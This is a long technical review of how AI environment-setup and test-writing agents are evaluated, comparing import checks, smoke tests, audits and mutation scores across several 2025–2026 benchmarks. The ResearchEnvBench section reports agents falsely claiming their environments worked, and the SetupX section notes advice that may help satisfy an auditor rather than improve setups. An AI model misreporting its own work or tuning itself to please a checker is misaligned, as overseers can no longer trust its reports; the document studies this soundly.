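The best results in March 2025 came from a GPT-4o agent that ran shell commands in a loop. It set up 22 of the 329 Python projects (6.7%) and 196 of the 665 JVM projects (29.5%). Six months later, *PIPer* (Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2025) reported results for GPT-5 writing Python setup scripts without feedback from the container. GPT-5 succeeded on an average of 25 projects per attempt, and on 43 in at least one of five attempts. These models are long out of date, so the scores are now mainly useful for studying the check.

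The projects were also unusually difficult. The researchers began with 2,590 Python repositories that met their activity and licence requirements, then dropped those with Docker files or an unusual or mixed dependency setup. On each of the remaining 391, they ran a fixed script that found the project's dependency file and installed what it listed. The script passed on 62, which they removed as too easy. This probably also removed most of the projects that would have passed in an untouched container, although that wasn't the purpose.

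### Is the static check too strict?

The GPT-4o agent's installation scripts returned exit code zero on 310 of the 329 Python projects, but only 22 of those setups passed the pyright import check. Counting every zero exit code as a success would have given a success rate of 94% instead of 7%. The 94% is partly an artefact, because the final script kept only commands that had already succeeded once. Either the agent left most environments incomplete, or pyright rejected many that worked.

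Two of EnvBench's researchers, both experienced Python developers, wrote setup scripts by hand for 30 of the projects. All 30 scripts finished without an error, but only 20 passed the import check. One project had 248 missing imports, and six of the other nine failures had only one or two. The causes included Python 2 modules left in a Python 3 codebase and imports that pyright couldn't follow, which installing more packages would not fix.

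If all 30 hand-made environments worked, the share of good setups that pass, *s*, is about 67%. With no false passes, a reported 6.7% would mean a true success rate of 10%, so false rejections at this rate can't explain most of the agent's failures. However, *s* is probably lower for agents, because the experts had helped design the check and could keep adding libraries until pyright reported no more errors. An agent that installs only what the program needs to run would fail the check if, say, the project's documentation folder imports a library for building web pages.

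Kovrigin and colleagues found many failures of roughly this kind when they examined GPT-4o's scripts for 40 repositories. In 22.5% of the repositories, the script omitted optional development packages, such as test tools and linters (programs that check code style). Whether that counts as a failure depends on the purpose of the environment, since a linter isn't needed to run the program but may be needed to work on it. In another 25%, the code imported a library that the configuration files didn't list, as with pandas in tempconv. The strict check is useful here because following the project's own instructions wouldn't have revealed the fault.

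The number of missing imports is also a rough measure, because EnvBench counts import statements, not libraries. If 60 files import the same missing library, installing one package fixes all 60 errors, while an environment with only five errors may need five different packages.

Kovrigin and colleagues used this count to train a small model, Qwen3-8B. To avoid running thousands of containers, they had GPT-4.1 read each script and predict its exit code and number of missing imports, *n*. The reward was max(1 − *n*/100, 0) if GPT-4.1 predicted that the script would finish, and zero if it predicted a crash.

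They then tested the model on Repo2Run's 420 repositories. A setup succeeds there if pytest can collect the tests without errors, which requires importing them, so this is in effect a runtime import check. With five attempts per repository, the original model succeeded on 32, and the model trained only with this reward succeeded on 77. Training on a static count therefore also improved results on a runtime check. This doesn't show that the two checks agree on individual environments, because much of the gain may come from more scripts running to completion. On EnvBench, the average number of scripts that crashed fell from 294 to 205 out of 329.

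Neither result shows whether the programs in these environments run. *SetupX* later examined this by re-auditing EnvBench setups. Older data from Cheng and colleagues gives some idea of how large the difference can be.

### What happens once the imports work

Cheng and colleagues built PyCRE, a tool that reads a piece of Python code and works out which libraries, in which versions, it needs. They tested it on 10,250 gists, single-file snippets that people had shared on GitHub. They first ran every snippet in a clean container. If it stopped with an import error, they ran it again with the libraries that PyCRE had chosen. These are the results for Python 2.7.18, the version that suited more of the snippets:

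| Outcome | Clean container | With PyCRE's libraries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import error | 5,515 | 1,645 | −3,870 |
| Finished successfully | 2,112 | 3,309 | +1,197 |
| Still running after one minute | 132 | 499 | +367 |
| Any other error | 2,491 | 4,797 | +2,306 |

PyCRE removed 70% of the import errors, but only 31% of the repaired snippets ran to the end. Another 9% were still running after a minute, and 60% stopped with a different error. Results were similar in Python 3.8.11, where import errors fell from 3,536 to 1,302 and 37% of the repaired snippets finished.

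Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the snippets themselves. Apart from import errors, the most common were `OSError`, `SystemExit` and `NameError`, which they attribute mainly to the design of the code and to missing inputs. For example, a gist may need a data file that its owner never shared, and installing different libraries won't provide it. They also suggest that snippets still running after a minute usually have no dependency problem, because most imports come at the top of a file. Counting those snippets as working raises the success rate for repaired snippets to 40%.

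Some of the other 60% are therefore good environments with code that can't run, rather than bad environments that an import check would have passed. An evaluator can't tell the two apart from the outside, and in both cases a clean import is weak evidence that the program will work. Code in maintained repositories should run more often than isolated snippets, since the repositories usually include the files they need and their developers have run the code.

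Cheng and colleagues compared PyCRE with three other ways of choosing libraries, including installing the package with the same name as each import. In both Python versions, the four methods still ranked the same by remaining import errors as by successful runs, though they differed less in successful runs. In Python 2, PyCRE left 979 fewer import errors than DockerizeMe, the weakest method, but produced only 323 more successful runs. An import check may therefore be good enough to compare setup tools while greatly overstating how many programs they get to work.

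### When a correct setup fails to import

A runtime import can fail even in a perfect environment. *Python Import as an Execution Boundary* (2026) presents a collection of such bugs. Chen and Li looked up every project name in PyPI, Python's main package collection, and found 113,622 source repositories that had changed in the previous six months. They searched three years of history for commits related to imports, which gave about 1.6 million candidates. Automatic filters cut these to 16,673, and reviewers read each one, looking for an import that caused the problem and a change that fixed it. This left 1,429 confirmed bugs in 1,302 repositories.

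Chen and Li checked the filters by reviewing random samples of rejected candidates. In the first filter's sample, two of 1,155 rejections (0.17%) were wrong. The filter rejected more than 1.5 million candidates, so the same rate implies that it missed roughly 2,700 bugs, almost twice as many as the study found. Because the sample contained only two misses, the true number could be anywhere from about 700 to 9,700. The proportions below describe the bugs that the filters could recognise, and bugs with vaguer commit messages may differ.

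Circular imports made up 945 of the confirmed bugs, or two-thirds. In a circular import, file A imports file B, which imports something from A before Python has finished loading A. The next largest groups were imports that led to the wrong module or name (177), optional libraries that the code treated as required (114), and other failures during import (99). Problems loading compiled extensions caused only 19. These are bugs that developers fixed in their own code, not a sample of what goes wrong in agents' setups, where missing libraries and problems with compiled code are likely to be far more common.

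Circular imports matter to evaluators because a setup agent can neither cause nor fix them without editing the project. Whether a circular import fails can also depend on which module loads first. Importing module A first may work while importing module B first fails. A generator that imports every module separately will therefore sometimes report a failure in an environment where the program, which always starts with A, runs normally.

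An import can also fail because of an unrelated package. When the shell program xonsh was imported, it searched for plugins to Pygments, a library that colours source code, and one broken plugin from another package could stop the whole search. An agent that installs extra packages for its own use could break a project this way.

Importing a file can have side effects, because its code may read other files, open network connections or start other programs. Of the 1,347 bugs that Chen and Li traced to code running during import, 33 did such things or changed security settings, and the rest stopped or disrupted the program. They also reviewed published security advisories and found 20 vulnerabilities that take effect during import, 14 of which let an attacker run any code. An evaluator should therefore run import checks on unfamiliar repositories inside a container. Starting a new Python process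 for each check, as Chen and Li do, is also sensible because it prevents one import from changing the result of the next.

Chen and Li then tested whether static tools could tell the faulty code from the repaired code. They reduced 228 cases to small pairs of programs, one from before the fix and one from after it. Pylint, another code checker, looked for circular imports, and pyright looked for missing ones. They repeated the test on the original projects where they could:

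| Tool and code | Warned before the fix | Warned before, silent after |
|---|---|---|
| Pylint, small programs | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Pyright, small programs | 48 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Pylint, original projects | 14 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Pyright, original projects | 12 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Pyright's perfect scores before the fix mean little, because Chen and Li ran it only on programs with a deliberately unresolvable import. The last column is more informative. Developers often fix these bugs by moving an import into the function that needs it, or by letting the program continue when the library is absent. The program then starts, but pyright still reports the import because the library is missing.

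This test changes the code but not the environment, while a setup benchmark does the opposite. Pyright's continued warning is correct when checking whether every library is installed, but a false alarm when checking whether the program starts.

### What an import check can establish

When a static check passes, pyright has found a matching file or stub in its search paths for each module the code imports by name, but the module may still fail to load. A successful runtime import shows that the imported file and everything it loaded ran to completion in that environment. It doesn't test files the import never reached or functions that were never called. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), a setup benchmark for research code, places pyright's count below four levels of runtime checks.

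Combining the two would cover some of the gaps. The evaluator can use a static tool to list every outside library that the source code imports, including inside functions, and import each one at runtime from an empty folder. For tempconv, this adds the command `python -c "import pandas"`, which fails in the container that T2 and T3 accept. Importing each library also catches those whose compiled parts don't load. Optional libraries remain a problem because the source code often doesn't make clear which ones the program can do without. If a working environment is available, running the same imports there shows which missing libraries to ignore.

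Like any generated test, the import list also needs to be run in the untouched container. If the project needs only Python's standard library or packages the container already includes, the check will pass there and so be useless. Kovrigin and colleagues do something similar when they compare the number of missing imports in each environment with the number left by an empty setup script.

Even the combined check would accept a container that has pandas but lacks the `tempconv` command. Also importing `tempconv` from the empty folder would detect this, but would still not read any temperatures.

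## Stronger checks run on the same environments

Several studies from 2026 let us compare a weak check with a stronger one in the same containers and see how much the weak one misses. None of them compares a generated smoke test with a hidden test suite, but some report enough data to roughly estimate a false pass rate, which is sometimes well above half.

### When the tests run but the program doesn't

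The setup agent HerAgent sorts commands into three levels, Installability, Testability and Runnability, and grades an environment by the highest level at which any command succeeds. Li and colleagues counted the projects that reached each level on three benchmarks: 122 of the Python repositories in Repo2Run's benchmark, the 40 Python projects in Installamatic-Bench, and the 50 projects in 14 languages in ExecutionAgent-Bench.

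| Benchmark | Installable | Testable | Runnable | Share of testable projects that also ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repo2Run | 120 | 110 | 55 | 50% |
| Installamatic | 36 | 34 | 25 | 74% |
| ExecutionAgent | 45 | 41 | 33 | 80% |

Few projects drop out between the first two levels, but many do between the last two. HerAgent repairs the environment whenever a command fails, so these results are for the repaired environments.

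Li and colleagues attribute the second drop partly to how developers write tests. Test suites often use mocks, which are stand-ins for things the program normally depends on. The tests of an online shop, for example, might replace its database with a mock that always returns the same two orders. Every test then passes in a container that has no database, but the shop crashes on startup. A smoke test catches this failure, which the suite misses, even though the smoke test doesn't compare any results. When a project has both a smoke test and a suite, this is a good reason to run both.

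The counts are weaker evidence for this than they seem. HerAgent accepts a version command as proof of Testability, and one successful command is enough, so a project can be among the 110 without running any unit tests. For such a project, comparing Testability with Runnability means comparing two smoke tests. To show that test suites miss problems that starting the program reveals, Li and colleagues would have to count the projects whose suite ran but whose program then failed to start.

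A version command can succeed even when the installed version doesn't work for the project. In a case from Li and colleagues' later work, an agent setting up DataHub, a catalogue for company data, installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. `node --version` would have succeeded, but Node 17 comes with a version of the encryption library OpenSSL that lacks an older hashing method needed by the tool that builds DataHub's web pages. The fault did not appear until seven steps later, when the agent tried the web pages.

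Many projects also have no program to start, because they are libraries that other programs import. HerAgent can't reach Runnability without a command at that level, so it either stops at Testability or finds something else to run. Both of the examples that Li and colleagues use to show that running is harder than testing are libraries:

- Axios sends web requests from JavaScript. HerAgent's `npm start` failed repeatedly before it worked, but in this project the command starts a small demonstration server for the library's own developers. The server doesn't exit by itself, so some of the failures may have come from waiting for an exit code.
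- commons-csv reads and writes CSV files in Java. Its unit tests passed, and the command that then failed three times was an optional speed benchmark.

People can use either library without either command. The number of libraries in each benchmark could therefore explain part of the difference between 50% and 80%.

The three levels also depend on the assumption that any environment that can run a project can also test it. This is false in the tempconv example, where `tempconv sample.csv` can succeed while `pytest` finds nothing to run. A table of all four combinations (the suite passes or fails, and the program starts or doesn't) would avoid the assumption and show how often each check detects failures that the other misses.

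The choice of level can change which design looks better. Li and colleagues switched off parts of HerAgent's repair system and ran each version once on the 50 ExecutionAgent projects, using the same commands for all of them:

| How HerAgent repairs its setup script | Testable | Runnable |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 32 | 26 |
| Only by rewriting the whole script | 27 | 21 |
| Only by trying single commands | 31 | 19 |

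Single commands alone score nearly as well on Testability as both methods together, so by that measure rewriting seems to add almost nothing. They score lowest on Runnability, however. The two simpler versions differ by only four projects on one measure and two on the other, which could be chance. The loss of seven runnable projects when HerAgent stops rewriting is less likely to be chance, and it barely shows in the Testability scores.

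### HerAgent's own checks against an outside one

In November 2026, Li and colleagues published a rebuilt HerAgent that no longer uses the three levels. It divides a setup into blocks, such as system packages, the programming language and the project's libraries, and the language model writes a light check for each one. For the block that prepares the tests, this might be `pytest --collect-only`, which finds the tests but doesn't run them. Once every block has passed, HerAgent reruns the whole recorded script, including the checks, in a clean container.

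The most useful results come from 54 repositories in SetupBench, a benchmark covering seven language ecosystems. Model-generated checks run on each environment, and SetupBench then decides the score with a command that the agent didn't choose. This command is meant to show that the project is ready for its users, and the setup counts only if the command prints "Setup successful".

Li and colleagues ran the complete system and six versions with parts replaced. They report percentages, which convert to these counts out of 54:

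| Version of HerAgent | Passed its own checks | Also passed SetupBench's | Failures that its own checks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 52 | 49 | 3 of 5 |
| Rewrites a failed block instead of repairing it | 49 | 40 | 9 of 14 |
| Runs single commands, with repairs | 47 | 42 | 5 of 12 |
| Runs single commands, undoing those that fail | 37 | 29 | 8 of 25 |
| Splits the script into eight arbitrary chunks | 37 | 26 | 11 of 28 |
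| Regenerates the whole script after a failure | 29 | 25 | 4 of 29 |
| Repairs blocks but doesn't save the repairs | 20 | 14 | 6 of 40 |

The last column approximates the false pass rate *f* that is missing from RATBench. It is not exact because a task counts as passed if any of three attempts succeeds, and an environment that fails HerAgent's own checks counts as a failure even if it would have passed SetupBench's command. Across all seven versions, the generated checks missed 46 of 153 failures (30%).

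The versions vary widely around that average. The checks missed about one failure in seven for the two weakest versions, but more than half for the complete system and for the version that rewrites blocks. Five failures are too few for a reliable rate, but the result of 9 out of 14 is consistent with them. An agent that stops once its own checks pass leaves mostly the failures that those checks miss, so a value of *f* measured on a weak agent would be too low for a strong one.

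The rankings also differ slightly between the two sets of checks. The version that rewrites blocks beats the one that uses single commands with repairs by 49 to 47 on HerAgent's generated checks, but loses by 40 to 42 on SetupBench's. Two other versions tie at 37 on the generated checks but differ by three tasks on SetupBench's. These gaps are too small to settle which version is better, but they do show how little the generated checks can distinguish between versions.

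Li and colleagues also report that, before the clean rebuild, the version that doesn't save its repairs passed its own checks on 36 tasks in the containers where it had been working. After HerAgent rebuilt the containers from the saved script, that version passed on only 20. The checks were equally strong both times, but the script left out repairs that the agent had made by hand. The complete system passed on 52 tasks both before and after the rebuild. An evaluator can use this method without a test suite by rebuilding the container from the agent's script and running the smoke test there.

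Even a simple command can expose a fault in an earlier setup step. While HerAgent was setting up the Cassandra database, the help command for Cassandra's administration tool, `bin/nodetool help`, failed in the fifth block. HerAgent traced the cause to the third block, which prepares the libraries and the build, then returned to the state before that block and fixed the problem there.

### Research code on graphics cards

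The hidden probes in *ResearchEnvBench* (March 2026) offer a wider range of checks on each environment. The benchmark has 44 AI research repositories, all created since January 2024 and all with at least 100 stars. The agent starts in a container that can use two graphics cards (GPUs) but contains no machine-learning libraries. When it finishes, the evaluation program removes its access and tests five things:

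1. **Imports:** Pyright counts the missing imports.
2. **Processor:** the project's training program, or the program that runs its finished model, works on an ordinary processor with the smallest possible settings.
3. **GPU visible:** the installed machine-learning library matches the GPU's driver and can reach the card.
4. **One GPU:** the environment can carry out real computation on a GPU.
5. **Several GPUs:** the project runs on more than one card at once.

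Some projects can't run without a GPU or can't use several, so the evaluators leave out probes that don't apply. The team tested four combinations of agent and model:

| Agent (model) | Missing imports | Processor | GPU visible | One GPU | Several GPUs | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.1-Codex) | 23.6% | 17 of 29 | 35 of 44 | 19 of 43 | 11 of 32 | 4 |
| Claude Code (GLM-4.7) | 26.6% | 16 of 29 | 40 of 44 | 21 of 43 | 12 of 32 | 17 |
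| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | 25.5% | 15 of 29 | 41 of 44 | 18 of 43 | 12 of 32 | 20 |
| NexAU (DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1) | 25.3% | 16 of 29 | 41 of 44 | 21 of 43 | 11 of 32 | 14 |

The best result on several GPUs is 37.5%. Newer models have replaced all four, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents, but the differences between the columns are still informative.

Between 80% and 93% of the environments passed the visibility check, which tests whether they can reach the GPU, but only 42% to 49% passed the one-GPU probe, which tests whether they can compute on one. For Sonnet 4.5, at least 22 of the 25 environments that failed the one-GPU probe must have passed the visibility check. The same arithmetic gives at least 15 of 24 for Codex. If the visibility check replaced the one-GPU probe, its false pass rate would therefore be at least 88% for Sonnet and 63% for Codex. The visibility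 check is so weak because it hardly involves the repository. An agent can pass it by installing a suitable version of PyTorch and nothing else.

The two checks also rank the agents differently. Sonnet 4.5 ties for first place on visibility and comes last on both the processor and one-GPU probes. Codex has the fewest missing imports and the best processor result, but the worst result on visibility. Most of these gaps are two or three projects.

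The repository *sapiens*, from Facebook's research group, shows how an import check can miss the fault. Its training program needs mmcv, a computer vision library. `import mmcv` can succeed when the library's compiled part is missing, and the program fails only when it reaches `import mmcv.ops`, which loads that part. Two agents left their environments in this state after each had spent more than ten minutes on setup and produced a container of nearly 12 gigabytes. A smoke test that imported mmcv would have passed both environments, but starting the training program exposed the fault at once.

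Each agent had to write a report about its own environment. The "False claims" column counts the times an agent reported that a capability worked but the matching probe failed. The benchmark's results don't include the total number of claims, so the share that was false is unknown. The four settings failed between 59 and 66 runtime probes each, and false claims amounted to 6% of these failures for Codex, 24% for NexAU, 29% for GLM-4.7 and 32% for Sonnet 4.5. Codex did better mainly because it often left a field empty when it was unsure. The other agents tended to conclude from a clean installation log that the project would run. One agent declared the project nano-vllm ready to run models, but the first probe failed because a compiled library was missing.

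Even the strictest of these probes is a smoke test, which shows that the project runs on several GPUs but not that training produces a good model. The team plans to add short training runs on artificial data and checks that the numbers are sensible. It also plans probes that allow for data and model weights that aren't freely available, so some current failures may be due to missing files rather than the environment. The researchers checked by hand that the projects could run, but don't say how many probes a correct, hand-made environment passes. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the agents.

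### An audit by two agents

A fixed list of probes needs somebody to write it for each repository. SetupX replaces the list with an audit by two language-model agents, a prosecutor and a judge, which inspect the container after the setup agent has finished. Zhou and colleagues give the prosecutor full access to the container and a fixed order of work:

1. It identifies the project's language and build system from files such as `pyproject.toml`.
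2. It reads the record of what the setup agent did.
3. It imports the project's core libraries, using the same copy of Python that the agent configured.
4. It looks in the README for example scripts and commands, and starts a representative selection of them.
5. It runs the test suite itself and compares the result with what the agent reported.
6. It writes a list of charges, each with evidence. The instruction for unclear cases is "when in doubt, prosecute".

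The judge then checks each charge separately, running one or two commands to confirm or refute it. It dismisses a charge if the evidence doesn't hold up, if the fault concerns an optional library, or if something outside the container caused the fault. The setup fails if the judge upholds any charge and passes otherwise.

Steps 3 and 4 also work for repositories that have no test suite. In the tempconv container without pandas, the prosecutor would find pandas in `requirements.txt`, fail to import it, and then fail to run `tempconv sample.csv`. The judge could confirm the charge with `python -c "import pandas"`. Step 4 does much the same as a generated smoke test, but if the only problem were a missing password, the judge would dismiss the charge, whereas the smoke test would fail the setup.

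The judge examines only what the prosecutor has charged, so it can correct false accusations but can't find faults the prosecutor missed. The instruction to prosecute in doubtful cases is meant to compensate for this limit.

SetupX also has a verifier that the setup agent can call during setup. The verifier may run commands but not install anything. Its instructions are to write a smoke test in a temporary folder and run it if a project has no tests.

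### What the 90% and the 38% measure

Zhou and colleagues audited eight systems on 100 Python repositories from the 2025 benchmark EnvBench. SetupX passed on 92, or 82 without its store of advice from earlier setups. Claude Code passed on 73 and the older setup agent ExecutionAgent on 59. The three specialised setup tools each have their own sign of success: a container recipe that builds, an installation command that returns zero, or a status code from the program that runs the setup. Success rates based on these signs were 23 to 52 percentage points higher than the audit's pass rates.

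EnvBench's setup tool has the largest gap. Zhou and colleagues write that 90% of its environments passed Pyright's import check, but only 38% passed when the prosecutor tested whether the libraries could be imported. Both halves of this comparison need correcting, though it would be strong evidence that static import checks miss most faults if it were right.

The 38% is the tool's pass rate under the whole audit, 54 points below SetupX's 92%. It reflects README commands and test suites, not just an import test. Timeouts and missing evaluation data also count as failures.

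The 90% probably isn't a Pyright result either, and it fits the exit codes of installation commands far better. Zhou and colleagues say they compared three signals, which include an installation command returning zero but not Pyright. In EnvBench's original results, 94% of the GPT-4o agent's scripts returned zero, but only 7% of its environments passed Pyright. Newer agents do better on Pyright, but even HerAgent, using GPT-5, passed it on only 42 of 96 EnvBench projects.

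On this reading, the comparison is still useful, but it evaluates a different check, the installation's exit code. At least 52 of the 62 environments that failed the audit came from installations that reported no error. If the audit's verdicts are right, treating a zero exit code as a pass would therefore have a false pass rate of at least 84%.

One reason for caution about those verdicts is that the same model, qwen3.5-plus, did the setup in all eight systems and also acted as prosecutor and judge. If it misses some kind of fault while installing a project, it may well miss the same fault during the audit. This would raise every system's score without obviously favouring any one of them.

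SetupX has an advantage over the other systems, though, because its store of advice reflects what this prosecutor tends to object to. Zhou and colleagues built the store partly from earlier audits, and told the model that wrote the advice to start with the prosecutor's charges. They removed all advice that came from the 100 test repositories, so the store did not contain the answers. Still, some of the ten points that the advice adds may come from satisfying the auditor and not from better environments in general.

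Zhou and colleagues do not report that people checked any of the verdicts on the 100 repositories. Reviewing a few dozen by hand would show how often the prosecutor and judge are wrong. Their job is harder than that of Chen and colleagues' EnvPilot judge, which only reads the record of a setup, because they must also choose which commands to run.

In a separate part of the study, three people independently rated each result on 22 tasks that require several repositories to work together, then settled their disagreements. Most of their five basic checks were smoke tests, such as importing the main module, calling `--version` or `--help`, and collecting the tests with pytest. SetupX and Qwen Code, another coding agent, each earned one of the top two of four grades on 17 of the 22 tasks. But SetupX earned the top grade, which requires the connected services to work fully, six times and Qwen Code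 once.

One of these tasks involved a Python library for the database TerminusDB. Some of the library's tests need a running database server. Both agents started the server and installed the library. SetupX then ran those tests, and 122 passed. Qwen Code stopped once pytest had collected 1,499 tests, and the raters gave it the lower grade mainly because it had never run the ones that use the server. That is a fair criticism of the agent, but it doesn't show that its environment was worse. The raters could have checked the environment by running the same tests in Qwen Code's container.

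The audit of 100 repositories also doesn't show how well the method works without a test suite, because Zhou and colleagues kept only repositories with detectable tests. They could have measured this on the same projects by hiding the tests from the prosecutor and repeating the audit. The share of failed setups it still detected would show how well the import and README steps work alone.

### Checks written by hand

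A benchmark's makers can also decide in advance what each environment must be able to do. In *EnvAgent*, Cheng, Low and colleagues (2026) did this for 54 repositories in seven programming languages. Twenty-one accompany published research, and the rest are well-known open-source projects. Their benchmark, EnvBench, is unrelated to the 2025 benchmark of the same name, and they are a different group from the PyCRE researchers.

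For each repository, the researchers wrote a list of requirements, on average about 39, and gave each a weight. A shared program then tests every item in the finished container. The 2,108 checks fall into three main groups, plus a single test that a whole container starts:

| Group | Checks | What most of them require |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 579 | Certain files and folders exist, or a file has certain content |
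| Configuration | 863 | An installation command succeeds, or a tool is available |
| Functionality | 665 | A build, test or run command returns zero |

Because people wrote the checks beforehand, every agent faces the same ones and can't choose an easy test for itself. Most of the checks are no deeper than generated smoke tests. Of the 665 functionality checks, 630 require only that a command returns zero, and 17 compare the program's output with an expected text. Some of the 630 commands run a project's test suite, which is a much stronger check, but the published totals don't separate these from commands that only start a program.

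Cheng and colleagues first record whether the container builds and starts. For those that do, they calculate the weighted share of checks passed, with partial credit for warnings. Their final score multiplies the share of containers that start by the average result among them, so dividing the final score by the first share recovers that average:

| Agent (model) | Containers that start, of 54 | Final score | Average check result where the container starts |
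|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-4.1) | 21 | 26.2% | 67% |
| Codex (GPT-4.1 mini) | 28 | 22.3% | 43% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 4) | 25 | 30.1% | 65% |
| Claude Code (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 20 | 18.2% | 49% |
| EnvAgent (GPT-4.1) | 48 | 70.1% | 79% |
| EnvAgent (GPT-4.1 mini) | 36 | 53.4% | 80% |
| EnvAgent (Claude Opus 4) | 49 | 74.0% | 82% |
| EnvAgent (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 41 | 50.6% | 67% |

A container can therefore start and still miss many of the requirements. In the first two rows, Codex with GPT-4.1 mini produced seven more working containers than with GPT-4.1, but it met far fewer of the requirements and had a lower final score. An evaluator who only checked whether the containers start would have picked the worse model.

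At least one of the published figures for EnvAgent with Gemini 2.5 Pro must be wrong. It produced 35 containers that start (64.8%) and received a final score of 66.8%. Under the formula, the final score can't be higher than the share of containers that start. A score of 66.8% would require an average check result of 103%.

A negative control would also improve the checks. Almost a quarter of them, 495, look only for files, folders or text inside files. Many of these, like the test that looks for `pyproject.toml` in tempconv, probably pass as soon as the repository is in the container. Cheng and colleagues give no score for a container that holds only the source code. Running the checks in such a container once for each repository would show how many points an agent gets just for copying in the source code.

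## What a passing smoke test says about correct code

Smoke tests suit environment setup because the agent only has to make existing code run. When an agent has written or changed the code, the evaluator also needs to know whether the code does what the task requires.

### The oracle problem

To judge a program's output, a tester has to know what the right output is. Finding this out is often harder than running the program, a difficulty researchers call the oracle problem. Anyone can tell whether a program has sorted a list of names correctly, but to check ALEAPP, which extracts records from phone data, a tester needs a phone image whose contents somebody already knows.

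A smoke test gets around this by using an implicit oracle, a rule that applies to almost any program, usually that it shouldn't crash. Because the rule doesn't depend on what the program is for, a generator can produce smoke tests for thousands of repositories that nobody has studied, but the tests can't detect a wrong answer.

Suppose that an agent rewrites the conversion in tempconv, the invented temperature converter, and drops the "+ 32" from the formula:

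```python
table["fahrenheit"] = table["celsius"] * 9 / 5
```

The program now reports that water boils at 180 °F. All four smoke tests still pass, and running T4 on a thousand other files wouldn't reveal the error, because the program would return zero every time.

A single assertion, a statement that a result must match an expected value, catches the fault:

```
printf 'celsius\n100\n' > boiling.csv
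tempconv boiling.csv | grep -q '^100,212'
```

The first command creates a table containing only 100 °C. The second searches the program's output for a line that begins with `100,212` and returns an error if there isn't one. The correct program prints `100,212.0` and passes, while the faulty one prints `100,180.0` and fails.

Checking one value doesn't prove the formula right, since adding 112 to every temperature would also turn 100 into 212. Also checking that 0 becomes 32 rules out every other straight-line formula. The evaluator also has to decide how exact the check should be. A test that accepts only `212.0` would fail a program that prints `212`, even though that output is consistent with tempconv's README.

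### What a crash reveals

Smoke tests do catch many of the mistakes that programmers make. Here is how the four tests would respond to several faults in tempconv, assuming that the evaluator reinstalls the program after each change:

| Fault | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| Syntax error in `cli.py`, such as a missing bracket | T3, T4 |
| Misspelled import at the top of `cli.py` | T3, T4 |
| `sample.csv` deleted | T4 |
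| Misspelled column name in the conversion | T4 |
| "+ 32" missing from the formula | none |
| Last row of the table missing from the output | none |

The first two faults make the program useless, and finding them takes seconds. If a documented command worked before the agent's change and fails afterwards in the same container, the agent has probably broken something. A failure is therefore much more informative than a pass. Debian treats its superficial tests the same way.

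In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a rough measure of how many faults tests can detect without assertions. They ran developer-written tests from eight projects on mutants of those projects. On average, a test detected about 121 mutants, and it still detected about 87 of them (72%) with its assertions removed.

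That is a surprisingly good result for the implicit oracle, but a generated smoke test would probably do worse. The developers' tests prepare data and go through about 11 steps each, so they run far more of the program than a help command does. Artificial faults may also cause crashes more often than real ones. For example, removing a function call can leave a later line without the data it needs. Agents can also run their code and fix crashes before submitting it, so the faults that remain may be less likely to cause a crash.

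### Copying expected values from the current output

A generator without an oracle can create a snapshot test by running the program and saving whatever it prints as the expected output. On the faulty tempconv, the generator would record that 100 °C is 180 °F. The test would pass until somebody fixed the bug, and then it would fail.

Language models can make the same mistake without running anything. A model that reads `celsius * 9 / 5` in the source code can work out that 100 gives 180, then write an assertion that expects 180. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) cites controlled experiments in which model-written assertions often described what the code did, not what it should have done.

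Snapshots are still useful when the program's behaviour should stay the same. An evaluator can record the output before an agent removes dead code or updates a library, then compare it with the output afterwards. The recorded output will reflect any old bugs, but fixing those is not part of the agent's task. Snapshots are much less useful for a bug fix or a new feature, where at least some of the output should change.

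### How often agents' tests check a result

Banik and colleagues studied the tests that agents add to real projects. They examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code) in 2,807 GitHub repositories. For each test file in a pull request, they combined the agent's changes into one patch, which gave 86,156 patches. They then used a program to search the added lines for assertions.

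A patch counted as strong if it compared a value or checked for a particular error, type or contained item. Weak patches had no assertion, or checked only that something existed, that a condition was true, that the code had called a function, or that the output matched a snapshot. By this measure, 80.2% of the patches were weak. Only 11.3% compared a value and made no other strong check, and another 5.7% combined at least two kinds of strong check.

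The 80.2% figure probably overstates the problem, because a patch contains only what the agent changed. If an agent renames a variable in a thorough test file, the patch contains no assertion and counts as weak. The results for newly created files are more reliable, because the patch is the whole file. For those files, the share of strong patches ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

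The classification relies on text patterns from widely used testing frameworks, and it agreed with human labels on 86.7% of a sample of 384 patches. It could miss a project's own checking functions. It could also rate a test too highly, because an assertion that 100 °C is 180 °F counts as strong even though it's wrong. Banik and colleagues don't count crash detection as an oracle, so a "weak" test can still catch crashes, and many of these tests are in effect smoke tests.

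The data end in July 2025, and Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure is weak evidence about today's agents. It is still a reason for evaluators not to treat the presence of test files, which Hora and colleagues counted, as proof that a project has a real test suite. Evaluators can quickly find the emptiest suites by counting assertions.

The strength of the checks may also depend on what the developer asks for. Strong checks appeared in 25.6% of patches for bug fixes and 24.9% of those for testing tasks, compared with 18.2% of those for new features. Banik and colleagues suggest asking for verification explicitly instead of expecting it to come with a new feature.

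### Suites written from a specification

The main alternative to a smoke test is to have an agent write a full test suite from a description of what the program should do. *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) measures how well this works on 165 open-source command-line applications. The agent receives a specification, typically over 5,000 words long, but not the program.

The researchers then run the agent's tests on the original program and on an average of 74 mutants, each of which violates one requirement. A test is valid if it passes on the original. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the valid tests detect. In a separate experiment, the same agents wrote the program itself from the specification, and the researchers ran their reference tests on the result.

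| Model | Mutation score | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
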